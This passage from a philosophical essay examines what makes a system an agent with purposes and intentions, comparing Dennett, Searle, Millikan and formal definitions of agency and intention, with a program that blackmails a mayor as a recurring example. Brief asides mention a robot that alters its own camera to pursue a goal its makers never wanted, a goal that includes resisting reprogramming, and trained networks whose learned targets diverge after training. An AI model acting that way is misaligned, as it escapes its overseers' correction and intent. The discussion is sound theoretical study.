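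Jonathan Bennett, who generally sided with Dennett, wanted a firmer rule. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposed that wants and beliefs explain behaviour only if they unify cases that no single mechanism unifies. He imagined an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One trigger and one movement cover all the cases, so we need not suppose that it wants food. Another animal might respond to many different sights and smells and get food in many ways. These situations have nothing in common except that in each, or in others like it, the animal can do something that will get it food. An observer who notices this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing which movements it will make.

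The thermostat fails Bennett's test because a single switch accounts for everything it does. A program can pass even though its source code is also one mechanism that covers every case. A chess program's code covers so many positions by searching for moves that lead towards checkmate, and nobody can describe what the search does across all of them without mentioning that goal. In a program like this, the purpose is part of a good description of the mechanism. By contrast, "print 'refuse' whatever the message" completely describes the simpler of the two refusing programs, and mentioning a wish to deter blackmailers would add nothing.

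### The robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a machine that seems to have a purpose until someone tests it. The robot rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and averages the colours in the image. Whenever the blue component passes a threshold, the robot fires a laser at the blue area. An observer would think it was trying to rid the world of blue objects.

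Suppose the robot enters a room where a grey projector is producing a blue hologram. It shoots at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector would remove the blue. If someone covers its camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot does not resist and begins shooting at yellow things. Alexander then gives it a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how projectors work. Its behaviour stays the same, because the module has no influence on the code that fires the laser.

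Alexander concluded that the robot executes behaviours and does not maximise or minimise anything. The US Department of Homeland Security might have built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, but that was the department's goal, not the robot's. Alexander compared it to overfitting a curve to say that the robot wants to minimise whatever its camera registers as blue, except for holograms. This explanation has the same fault as the story about the lectern, because the observer has chosen the goal to match behaviour that was already known.

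Alexander was right about this robot, but one of his reasons is too broad. He wrote that the robot "does exactly what it says in its program", which is equally true of a chess computer. In the replies, Wei Dai suggested replacing it with a robot that usually behaves the same way but runs a different program. This second robot models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns lower utility to outcomes that contain blue cells. It also only runs its code, but it shoots because it predicts that shooting will leave less blue.

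Another reader pointed out that Wei Dai's robot could get the same result by altering its camera to see less blue, unless its utility function required the grid to match reality. If the robot altered its camera, it would be pursuing a purpose its makers never had and would not have wanted.

*Agent*, a short essay on what makes AI systems dangerous, describes an agent as something that does things on purpose and lists the parts it needs: a boundary with its environment, input and output channels, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a way of using the model and values to choose actions. Alexander's robot has only a boundary, a camera and a laser, while Wei Dai's has a crude version of every part.

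One of Alexander's readers proposed a stricter test, under which a robot really has a goal only if it would also fight off anyone who tried to reprogram it. That seems too strict, since a chess program aims at checkmate but does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off, because its model of the world includes the chessboard but not the owner.

### The wasp at the burrow

In a similar, long-told story, a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the best-known version, this happened forty times without the wasp pulling the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but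 is a blind routine. Dennett used the story for decades, partly to discuss the fear that people are sphexish too.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions with one wasp, but he also found a second colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American *Sphex* that did the same after the cricket had been moved four times on two of the days and seven times on another. A popular science book of 1931 mentioned both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result. Keijzer identified this book as the source for the engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose account made the story famous among cognitive scientists but left out the Peckhams' result.

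In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the largest test that Keijzer described. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different places. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may be useful. Walter Teschner noted that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought that prey could get stuck if a wasp pulled it in backwards without first going in again.

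Dennett and Hofstadter's general point does not depend on the facts about wasps, since someone could easily build a machine that repeated itself for ever. But the real experiments give reason not to draw conclusions from one failure, because a wasp that gets stuck in this test may still adapt in other parts of her work. The nervous systems of the wasps that broke out of the loop presumably obeyed physical laws just as strictly as those of the wasps that did not. The evidence against purpose in the wasps that stayed stuck was that they kept doing something that did not get the cricket into the burrow, not that a mechanism was responsible.

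### Borrowed purposes

John Searle thought good predictions were the wrong kind of evidence that a machine has purposes. He held that people's thoughts are about things in their own right, whereas a machine's states are about things only because people use or interpret them that way. Philosophers call these original and derived intentionality. An encyclopedia contains information about Peru only because people wrote it and can read it. Searle thought a chess computer likewise aims to win only in the sense that its users treat some of its outputs as moves and one result as a win.

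In his best-known argument, Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for answering one set of Chinese symbols with another. People outside receive sensible answers, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the person does not. One could also reply that a system may be able to pursue a goal without understanding much. Searle would answer that a goal also has to be about something, and that nothing in a chess program is about chess until someone interprets it that way.

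Dennett replied by imagining a person who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to protect the hibernation capsule. Because the builder will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, escape danger and make its own plans. Searle would regard all its purposes as borrowed from the builder. But natural selection shaped human bodies in much the same way, as vehicles that protect and pass on genes, so human purposes would be borrowed too. One can object that natural selection has no purposes to lend. But if human purposes arose without being borrowed, it is hard to see why a robot's own purposes could not arise from the work of a builder who has them.

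Dennett's reply weakens the inference that an aim isn't the robot's own just because somebody gave it that aim. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge also gets the aim from someone else, and may work out ways of holding it that the general never considered. The reply doesn't prove, though, that the robot understands anything.

Searle's distinction still influences how people describe AI. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic tools" for systems that can pursue specified goals with some independence but whose objectives come from human design and use. They accept that describing such systems "as if" they had goals can be reasonable, but they separate this from the question of whether the systems have intentions in a stronger sense. Observers' impressions cannot settle that question, because people see purposes almost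 everywhere. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues cite, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles saw the shapes chasing and escaping from one another. This tendency is less of a problem for Dennett than it may seem, because his test is whether supposing a purpose leads to successful predictions, not how natural the supposition feels.

### Purposes from history

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan explained a mechanism's purposes by how it came to be there. Dretske distinguished what triggers a movement from what set up the connection between trigger and movement. Suppose a rat learns to press a bar when it hears a tone, because pressing then brings food. Before training, some state of the rat's brain already registered the tone but did not move its paw. Training made that state cause the pressing because the state registered the tone. What the state indicates is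 therefore part of the reason it now moves the paw. A thermostat also contains a part that registers temperature, but an engineer connected that part to the boiler, so the reason for the connection is the engineer's.

This directly answers the second premise, because a full account of which instruction triggered an act does not explain how the instruction came to be there. On this view, if someone writes every rule by hand, the program's purposes belong to the author, but a program that adjusts its own connections according to the results of its actions might acquire its own. Dretske still thought that the computers of the 1980s lacked something essential to a rational agent.

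Millikan gave selection a similar role. On her account, the function of a heart is to pump blood, because earlier hearts' pumping helps to explain why animals still have hearts. Their thumping noise does not help to explain this. A function in this sense requires no understanding. Keijzer quotes Millikan as saying that the wasp seems not to grasp what its own routine is for, but on her account the routine can still be for something.

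Dennett's vending machine example shows how history can matter. A machine built to accept US quarters also accepts certain Panamanian coins, which American mints struck from the same stock. Suppose someone chooses the machine for its ability to detect the Panamanian coins and ships it to Panama. Accepting a US quarter there would be a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett agreed with Millikan that this depends on someone having chosen the machine for that ability. If it arrived by accident, the first coin it accepts is neither a success nor an error.

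Theories that base purpose on a thing's history explain well what counts as a malfunction, but they can attribute purposes to one thing and not to another that behaves the same way. Suppose two programs are identical, but one was produced by long training and the other by random typing. Dretske and Millikan would have to say that only the first has purposes, even though a mayor targeted by either would have the same reason to fear it.

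Bennett's objection to Dennett's appeals to evolution is another difficulty for Millikan. People attributed wants and beliefs to animals for centuries before anyone thought of natural selection, so he thought the concepts must rest on how an animal behaves, or would behave, in various environments. Millikan could reply that people also recognised water long before they knew what it was made of. But she would still need a further reason to prefer ancestry to behaviour in the case of the lucky program.

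### The land mine

A soldier buries a land mine to injure enemy troops. When somebody steps on it, the pressure closes a contact and the charge explodes. The harm is purposeful, but the purpose is the soldier's. The mine reacts the same way whether an enemy, a friend or a cow steps on it, and it does nothing if the enemy takes another path. A single trigger mechanism explains everything it does, so it fails Bennett's test as clearly as the thermostat does.

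Searle, Dretske and Millikan could all accept this description and agree that a mine that fails to explode is defective only because its makers wanted it to explode. A mine can also outlast its makers' purpose. If a farmer steps on one thirty years after the war, it works as its makers intended, although by then nobody may want to hurt anyone in that field.

The crime boss could use software in the same way, by running a script that sends the mayor's file to a newspaper at midnight unless a payment has arrived. If the newspaper has closed, the message bounces and the script stops. A more elaborate program might detect this, find another outlet that the mayor's voters read, and send the file there. The boss wrote or bought both programs, and both follow their instructions exactly. But the boss's purpose doesn't explain everything about the second program that a purpose could, because the boss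 may never have heard of the outlet it chose.

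## How does an agent that optimises differ from a mechanism that executes?

The boss's midnight script and the program that finds another outlet clearly differ, but it is hard to define the difference for systems in general. Several researchers have tried, mostly with mathematics. Their definitions are easiest to compare in a case where different programs do the same harm.

Suppose the city has four news outlets. Every evening a bulletin describes them and the voters who follow them, and at midnight the boss's computer sends one of them some of the mayor's secrets. The boss could install any of three programs:

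- A fixed rule sends the secrets to the Gazette, whatever is in the bulletin.
- A lookup table lists every possible bulletin with an outlet beside it. The program finds tonight's bulletin and uses the outlet in that row.
- A planner estimates how much support the mayor would lose through each outlet and picks the one with the largest loss.

Tonight the table row contains "Gazette", and the planner's estimate is also highest for the Gazette. The mayor sees the same headline in the morning in all three cases.

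### Two ways to explain the same behaviour

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They compared two families of hypotheses about a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives the next output directly from what has happened so far. An agent hypothesis consists of a utility function and a model of the environment, which the agent uses to choose the action with the highest expected utility, though it may make mistakes at some constant rate.

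Each hypothesis gives a probability to the outputs the system produced. Let *D* be the weighted average of these probabilities over the device hypotheses, and *G* the weighted average over the agent hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues gave the two families equal odds at the start, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is *G*/(*G* + *D*).

The test case is a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depends on the previous move and on what is in the square ahead, which allows more than 10^14 rules. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives both families' scores for six paths. A lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

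| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still favours an agent because the blue balloon is so hard to reach. The rule "turn right at a wall" describes the wall-following triangle's path without referring to any goal, though an observer might suppose that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only if the hypotheses allow for changes of goal. Without that allowance, its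 agent score was 92.1 and the device explanation was favoured.

We can apply the same formulas to the boss's programs. Suppose there are four possible goals, one of which is hurting the mayor, and no two of them favour the same outlet on any night. A single night then provides no evidence about whether a program is an agent or a device. The device family gives each outlet the same probability, so the Gazette gets 1/4. An agent whose error rate could be anything picks its best outlet with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6, so the Gazette's probability also averages 1/4 over the four goals. The probability of an agent therefore stays at one half for all three programs.

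Ten nights with ten different bulletins give a clearer result. If the planner always picks the outlet that hurts the mayor most, *D* is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, while *G* is about 1/44, which favours an agent by roughly 24,000 to 1. A lookup table with the same outlets in those ten rows gets the same figure, because the calculation uses only inputs and outputs. If the Gazette suits the four goals on three, three, two and two of the nights, the probability that the fixed rule is an agent is only about 26 per cent.

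These figures depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. If "bring readers to the Gazette" were on the list of goals, the fixed rule would look like an agent that never makes a mistake. The figures also depend on the prior, meaning the weight each hypothesis has before any evidence. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues halved a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. "Always the Gazette" is very short, so with this prior the observer would classify the fixed rule as a device much more firmly.

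Such a prior brings a new difficulty, because anyone can rewrite an agent as a device by adding a general planning program to its description. A device explanation therefore never has to be longer than the agent explanation by more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues considered also penalising long computations, which counts against devices that plan. But agent hypotheses incur no penalty for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested counting the length of the utility function twice. The resulting probability depends partly on the observer's choices, and Orseau and colleagues call it subjective.

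The lookup table's high score agrees with how Orseau and colleagues described a neural network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play at a high level by reacting only to the position on the board, without searching through future moves. But "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than the long list of numbers inside it, so they thought there was a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards it.

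### What if the act had a different effect?

A calculation based on actual behaviour can lead us to mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It also points out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a description of its goal cannot be shorter than a description of its behaviour. For these reasons, the paper instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

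Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, its choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets some cheese. An arrow in the causal graph represents each of these effects:

direction → position → cheese

The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse should go right.

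Kenton and colleagues then added a "mechanism" for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that it is on the right. The mechanism for direction is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can now test the mouse in three steps:

1. The experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese is.
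2. The experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. If the mouse again reverses its choice, its decision rule also depends on the ice.
3. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds, its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

The procedure uses these results to identify the direction as a decision and the cheese as its goal. Kenton and colleagues proved that it recovers the correct graph, but only under demanding assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good rules without a reason. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the graph, the mouse's position will appear to be its goal.

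To apply the test to the boss's programs, suppose the Gazette's readers get tired of scandals and start supporting any politician it attacks. This shows up in opinion polls but not in the bulletin. A planner that corrects its estimates from polls will pick another outlet after a few nights. The fixed rule will keep sending secrets to the Gazette, and so will the table on any night when the row contains "Gazette". Of the three programs, only the planner adapts, so it is the only agent.

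The boss could get round this by enlarging the table so that each row covers a bulletin and all the polls so far. The table would then change outlets on the same night as the planner. New polls would change the table's inputs and not its rows, but they don't change the planner's code either. Whether the enlarged table passes depends on whether the experimenter treats the polls as ordinary inputs or as information about how the world works. If the decision rule is defined as what the program would do tonight for each possible bulletin, the polls change the enlarged table's rule too.

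Kenton and colleagues discussed a simpler borderline case. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it will not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy usually does not adapt when its environment changes.

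### The bottle cap and the valley

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan wanted a definition of an optimiser that would let him identify one from its source code, without running it. He was concerned that someone who trains a neural network to control a machine might unknowingly produce a network that does its own optimising. Its target might match the intended one during training but lead to unwelcome results later. A definition based on how hard a system is to predict mechanically would not help someone who already has the code.

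Under another possible definition, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be with the system absent or doing something random. This would make a bottle cap an optimiser, because far more water stays in a bottle with a cap than without one. Filan thought the cap was only a rigid object that some optimiser had designed.

One could exclude the cap because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is so simple a description. Filan's liver is harder to exclude, though it seems wrong to say that it is optimising Filan's bank balance. The liver is very complicated, and without it Filan would be dead and unable to earn anything. It is also difficult to think of a change in its behaviour that would greatly increase the balance.

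Filan thought that a better definition would refer to an algorithm's internal details. Gradient ascent, for example, repeatedly adjusts a guess to increase some quantity, and a reader can find that step in the code. The planner has a similar step, in which it compares the mayor's losses and keeps the largest, but the fixed rule and the lookup table have no such step. In a later review of the post, Filan still thought of agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", but knew of no definition that captured it.

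One commenter argued that optimisers exist only in the minds of observers who don't understand how a system works. Filan replied that someone can understand an algorithm completely, and reproduce it at will, and still recognise it as an optimisation algorithm.

Another commenter suggested that the cap and liver are useful because of their origin, since both are "downstream from an optimiser". Filan answered that, by this wording, the Earth's crust would be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter then added that the optimiser must be one of the thing's causes, which excludes the crust.

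Alex Flint's account, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, relies on robustness instead. Flint defined an optimising system as part of the world that moves predictably from a wide range of starting points to a small set of targets, and continues to do so after disturbances. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess still reaches the same answer if someone overwrites the guess partway through. A bottle with its cap on doesn't qualify because water that gets outside doesn't tend to go back in. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies only weakly because a small barrier can stop it.

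This definition applies to whole systems, so Flint would consider the boss's computer together with the city's press. If the Gazette closes, the fixed rule fails just as the midnight script did. A table with a row for this closure can still harm the mayor, and a planner may cope with problems that nobody anticipated. The programs therefore differ in degree. Kenton and colleagues objected that such an account does not identify which part of an optimising system is the agent.

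### A goal for every program

All these accounts assume that some systems pursue goals and others do not. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, doubted that anyone can tell the two apart by asking whether a system's behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. Their framework describes only how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. An observer then looks for an imaginary environment, with its own definition of success, in which this behaviour gives the greatest chance of succeeding at least once.

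Such an environment is easy to construct for the fixed rule. Every night that the program sends the secrets to the Gazette, it has a one-half chance of success, but it gets no feedback on whether it has succeeded. If it ever does anything else, it loses all further chance of success. A program that always follows the rule is certain to succeed eventually. A program that first breaks the rule on the fourth night has only three chances, so its probability of success is 1 − (1/2)^3, or 7/8. The fixed rule is therefore better than every other policy in this environment.

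The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a similar construction works for every deterministic policy, meaning one that never acts at random. For the lookup table, any departure from the rows lowers the program's chance of success in the imaginary environment. Every possible bulletin must have some chance of arriving there, because the program's response to a bulletin that never arrives can't affect its chance of success.

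A random policy cannot be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of other policies and at least one of them does at least as well. The policies that are uniquely best for some goal are therefore exactly the deterministic ones. If agents are the systems that behave optimally for some goal, their behaviour has no special feature that identifies them.

McGregor and colleagues presented this as a challenge to the method of Orseau and colleagues, which assumes that the observer already has well-defined families of agents and devices. The challenge is serious but does not refute the method. In the grid, the observer knew the environment and considered only four goals, so it did not consider an imaginary environment that punished every departure from a path. A prior that favours short descriptions would also penalise such an environment, because describing it requires stating the whole rule.

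McGregor and colleagues accepted that explaining a real agent in this way would rarely be useful. Their framework has no measure of which goals are better explanations, and they suspected that limits on memory or computation would provide one. Such limits also change the mathematical result. For example, the best policy for a driver who cannot remember how many junctions they have passed may be to choose at random.

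Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, used a system's internal states as well. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo considered machines whose internal state changes with each input and determines the output. An observer may interpret each internal state as a set of beliefs about the hidden part of the world only if two conditions hold. Every change of state must match the change in belief that Bayes' rule requires, and every output must be the best one given those beliefs and some chosen reward.

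In the example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. If the number is 0, one input changes it to 1/4 and the other to 2/3, as Bayes' rule requires. The machine gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. Edward Sondik had already shown that this policy is optimal for the problem.

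The beliefs do not have to be true, and it does not matter who built the machine or why. The conditions exclude a planner that updates its beliefs only approximately, but the fixed rule satisfies them trivially. It needs just one internal state, and it is optimal for a problem in which there is nothing to learn and the Gazette always gives the highest reward.

### Turning the planner into a table

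Suppose the boss runs the planner on every possible bulletin, writes each choice into the lookup table, and then deletes the planner. To keep the case simple, assume that this planner uses only the bulletin and not the polls. If the bulletin answers twenty yes-or-no questions, the table will have 1,048,576 rows. It will do whatever the planner would have done, but it will never estimate the mayor's losses or compare one outlet with another. The accounts disagree about whether anything important has gone:

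| Account | Status of the new table | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | An agent, with the same probability as the planner | Behaviour in the situations that arose |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but one together with the process that filled it in | Behaviour if actions had different effects |
| Filan | Not an optimiser, but the product of one | Internal structure |
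| Flint | Part of an optimising system, within the range its rows cover | Recovery from disturbances |
| McGregor and colleagues | Identical to the planner | Behaviour for all possible inputs |
| Biehl and Virgo | Solves the same problem, if its internal states match the planner's beliefs | Internal states that can represent beliefs |

Biehl and Virgo's account considers what is inside the system but does not distinguish the table from the planner. Several internal states can represent the same belief, so an observer can assign to each of the table's states the belief that the planner would have held. The table lacks the step that compares outcomes, but their definition doesn't require one.

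The most useful account depends on what somebody wants to know. A journalist who wants to predict tomorrow's headline can ignore the difference between the table and the planner. The difference matters a lot if the boss decides to target the chief of police instead, because changing the planner's goal might take one line, whereas the whole table would need new entries. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online essay about machine learning, describes a similar trade-off in programs that learn policies directly from rewards. Training does the planning in advance, so the finished program needs only one quick calculation instead of a search, but a policy that is optimal for one reward may do very badly for another.

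A complete table also becomes impossible to build as the range of situations grows. For a bulletin with 300 yes-or-no questions, a table covering every combination of answers would need about 10^90 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that acts well across so many situations cannot be a lookup table, so its behaviour is evidence about its internal structure. This evidence does not prove that the system plans, since a network like AlphaGo's can respond well to new positions without searching ahead. *Defining optimization*, a description of a research programme, makes a related distinction between a definition of optimisation and a practical way to decide whether a system fits it.

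A program can carry out blackmail with very few rows. The boss's might have only two, "if the money arrives, delete the file" and "if it does not, publish the file". Describing such a small program by its goal is no shorter than listing its rows, and the program contains no search for us to find. The boss might have written those rows after calculating how to frighten the mayor, or someone might have typed them at random. To tell which, we would have to ask whether the process that produced the rows would have produced different ones if publishing the file had done the mayor no harm.

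## Which effects of a program's action are intended?

We can test whether the crime boss publishes the secrets to make the mayor lose support or to sell more copies of the Gazette by supposing, in turn, that each effect will happen whatever the boss does. The boss would still have a reason to publish if the Gazette were going to sell the extra copies anyway, but not if the mayor were going to lose the support anyway.

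Under the fixed-outcome test, an outcome is an intended effect of an act if the agent would no longer prefer the act when the outcome was certain to happen anyway. The test is about choices, not feelings, so it looks suitable for programs. But it needs refining, because an agent can have several reasons for one act, and because an outcome may depend on the act on some occasions but not others.

### Fixing an outcome in a causal model

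A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine some of the variables, and the equations determine the rest. A small model of the boss's choice has four variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- *P*: the boss publishes the secrets.
- *L*: the mayor loses support.
- *S*: the Gazette sells more copies.
- *F*: other targets take fright and pay.

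The equations are *L* = *P*, *S* = *P* and *F* = *L*. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If an intervention sets *L* to 1, *F* also becomes 1, because the other targets react to the mayor's loss of support whatever its cause. *P* and *S* do not change. By contrast, learning that the mayor has lost support would be evidence that the boss had published.

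Suppose the payments are worth 10 to the boss and publishing reduces the boss's utility by 1. Publishing then yields 9 and keeping quiet yields 0. If an intervention sets *S* to 1, keeping quiet still yields 0, so the boss does not intend the extra sales. If it sets *L* to 1, the payments follow and keeping quiet yields 10, which is more than publishing yields. Setting *F* to 1 has the same result. The boss therefore intends the payments as an end and the mayor's loss of support as a means.

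Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned this reasoning into a general definition. Their agent has a probability for each way the world might work and a utility for every combination of values, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An agent who does act *a* intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to some set *O* that meets two conditions:

1. If an intervention gave the variables in *O* the values they would have after *a*, some alternative act *b* would be at least as good as *a*.
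2. No smaller set within *O* has this property.

In symbols, the first condition is EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* as *a* would leave it), where EU is expected utility.

The act must also be intentional, which requires that the agent had at least one other option and none that was better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this to Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens because a thought unnerves him. He had no alternative at that moment, so he did not let go intentionally. By the same reasoning, a program that sends a file because of a memory fault does not send it intentionally.

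### Louis, Rufus and Sibella

An example shows the reason for the second condition. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis because of an inheritance, Sibella's death is worth nothing to him, and going to jail is worth −200. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not specify the probability of jail. If it is one in ten, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 100 − 20, or 80.

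In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. Planting the bomb again yields 80. The table gives his utility if he does *not* plant the bomb but an intervention brings about some of the deaths anyway:

| Deaths that happen anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

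In the first version, fixing Rufus's death alone brings the alternative above 80, so Louis intends it. Fixing both deaths also does so, but Sibella's death adds nothing, so that set is not minimal and her death is a side effect.

In the second version, a simple fixed-outcome test that considers one death at a time leads to the absurd conclusion that Louis intends neither. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, since 80 is more than 50. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Not planting the bomb would be worth more than 80 only if both deaths were going to happen anyway, so Louis intends both.

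### What would the agent have done instead?

The definition compares the act with a chosen set of alternatives, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. Their example of a philanthropist called Daniel shows why the definition can fail if this set includes everything else the agent could have done.

Daniel can pay for a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or for one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs him 1 to run. The first programme yields 8, the second 6 and doing nothing 0, so he chooses the first.

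If five schools were going to get support anyway, the second programme would yield 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is better than 8, so the schools satisfy the definition by themselves. If support for the four clinics were certain instead, the best alternative would yield only 5. Daniel therefore intends to support the schools but not the clinics, although he cares about them equally.

The problem disappears if doing nothing is the only action in the reference set. Five certain schools would then yield 5 and four certain clinics would yield 4, each less than 8. All nine would yield 9, so Daniel intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

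Comparing an act only with doing nothing can miss some of the agent's intentions. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin a new pair of shoes, or save George, which would not. Each life is worth 10, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the effort of any rescue reduces utility by 1. The agent saves George, for a utility of 9 instead of 8.5. Compared with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George, but a comparison with saving Tom and Jim shows that it also intends to spare the shoes, since saving the two men would yield 19 if the shoes were safe. They suggest including the default act in the comparison, and sometimes the act that society regards as right.

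An observer can use this freedom to hide an intention. Suppose the boss sends the file to the Gazette, and the observer compares this only with sending it to another outlet that would ruin the mayor just as thoroughly. Because the mayor is ruined either way, the boss seems to intend only a lower fee or a faster reply. If the observer adds the option of sending nothing, the ruin seems intended again.

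### Choosing the variables

The answer also depends on how the model divides up events. In one version of the trolley problem, a trolley is heading for five people. An agent can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

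This is the problem of closeness that troubled Foot and Quinn. The definition does not solve it, but leaves the decision to whoever builds the model. There is some hope of a principled choice when a program predicts consequences, because the program has its own variables, which may or may not separate the collision from the death.

A poor choice of variables can also make the definition miss an effect that the agent intends. Suppose studying costs a student 1 and leads to good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are each worth 10, so studying yields 19. If good grades were certain, the job would follow and not studying would yield 20. The grades therefore form a minimal set on their own, and the definition leaves out the job, even though the student wants it just as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the model by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that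 the grades bring. That feeling and the job then form another minimal set, so the student intends both.

### From variables to outcomes

So far the definition identifies the variables an agent intends to affect. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to *bring about* a value of a variable only if the agent considers that value possible and no other possible value is better.

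Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, thought this addition was a mistake and built a new definition in three steps, starting with the intention to cause a single outcome. An agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car.

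They then allowed for several reasons at once, as in the case of Louis. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and none of these benefits would be enough on its own. An outcome now counts as intended if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that together pass the test. Alice also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but that outcome does not belong to such a set.

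The last step restricts the intention to particular circumstances, called settings. For example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. In some settings the signal fails to arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and reaches the minefield anyway. The spy intentionally causes a submarine to reach the minefield only in the settings where it goes there because of the signal.

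The full definition applies to a policy π and an alternative policy π′ from the reference set. *Y* is a set of variables, and *W* specifies the settings in which an intervention fixes each of them. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of *Y* in those settings if

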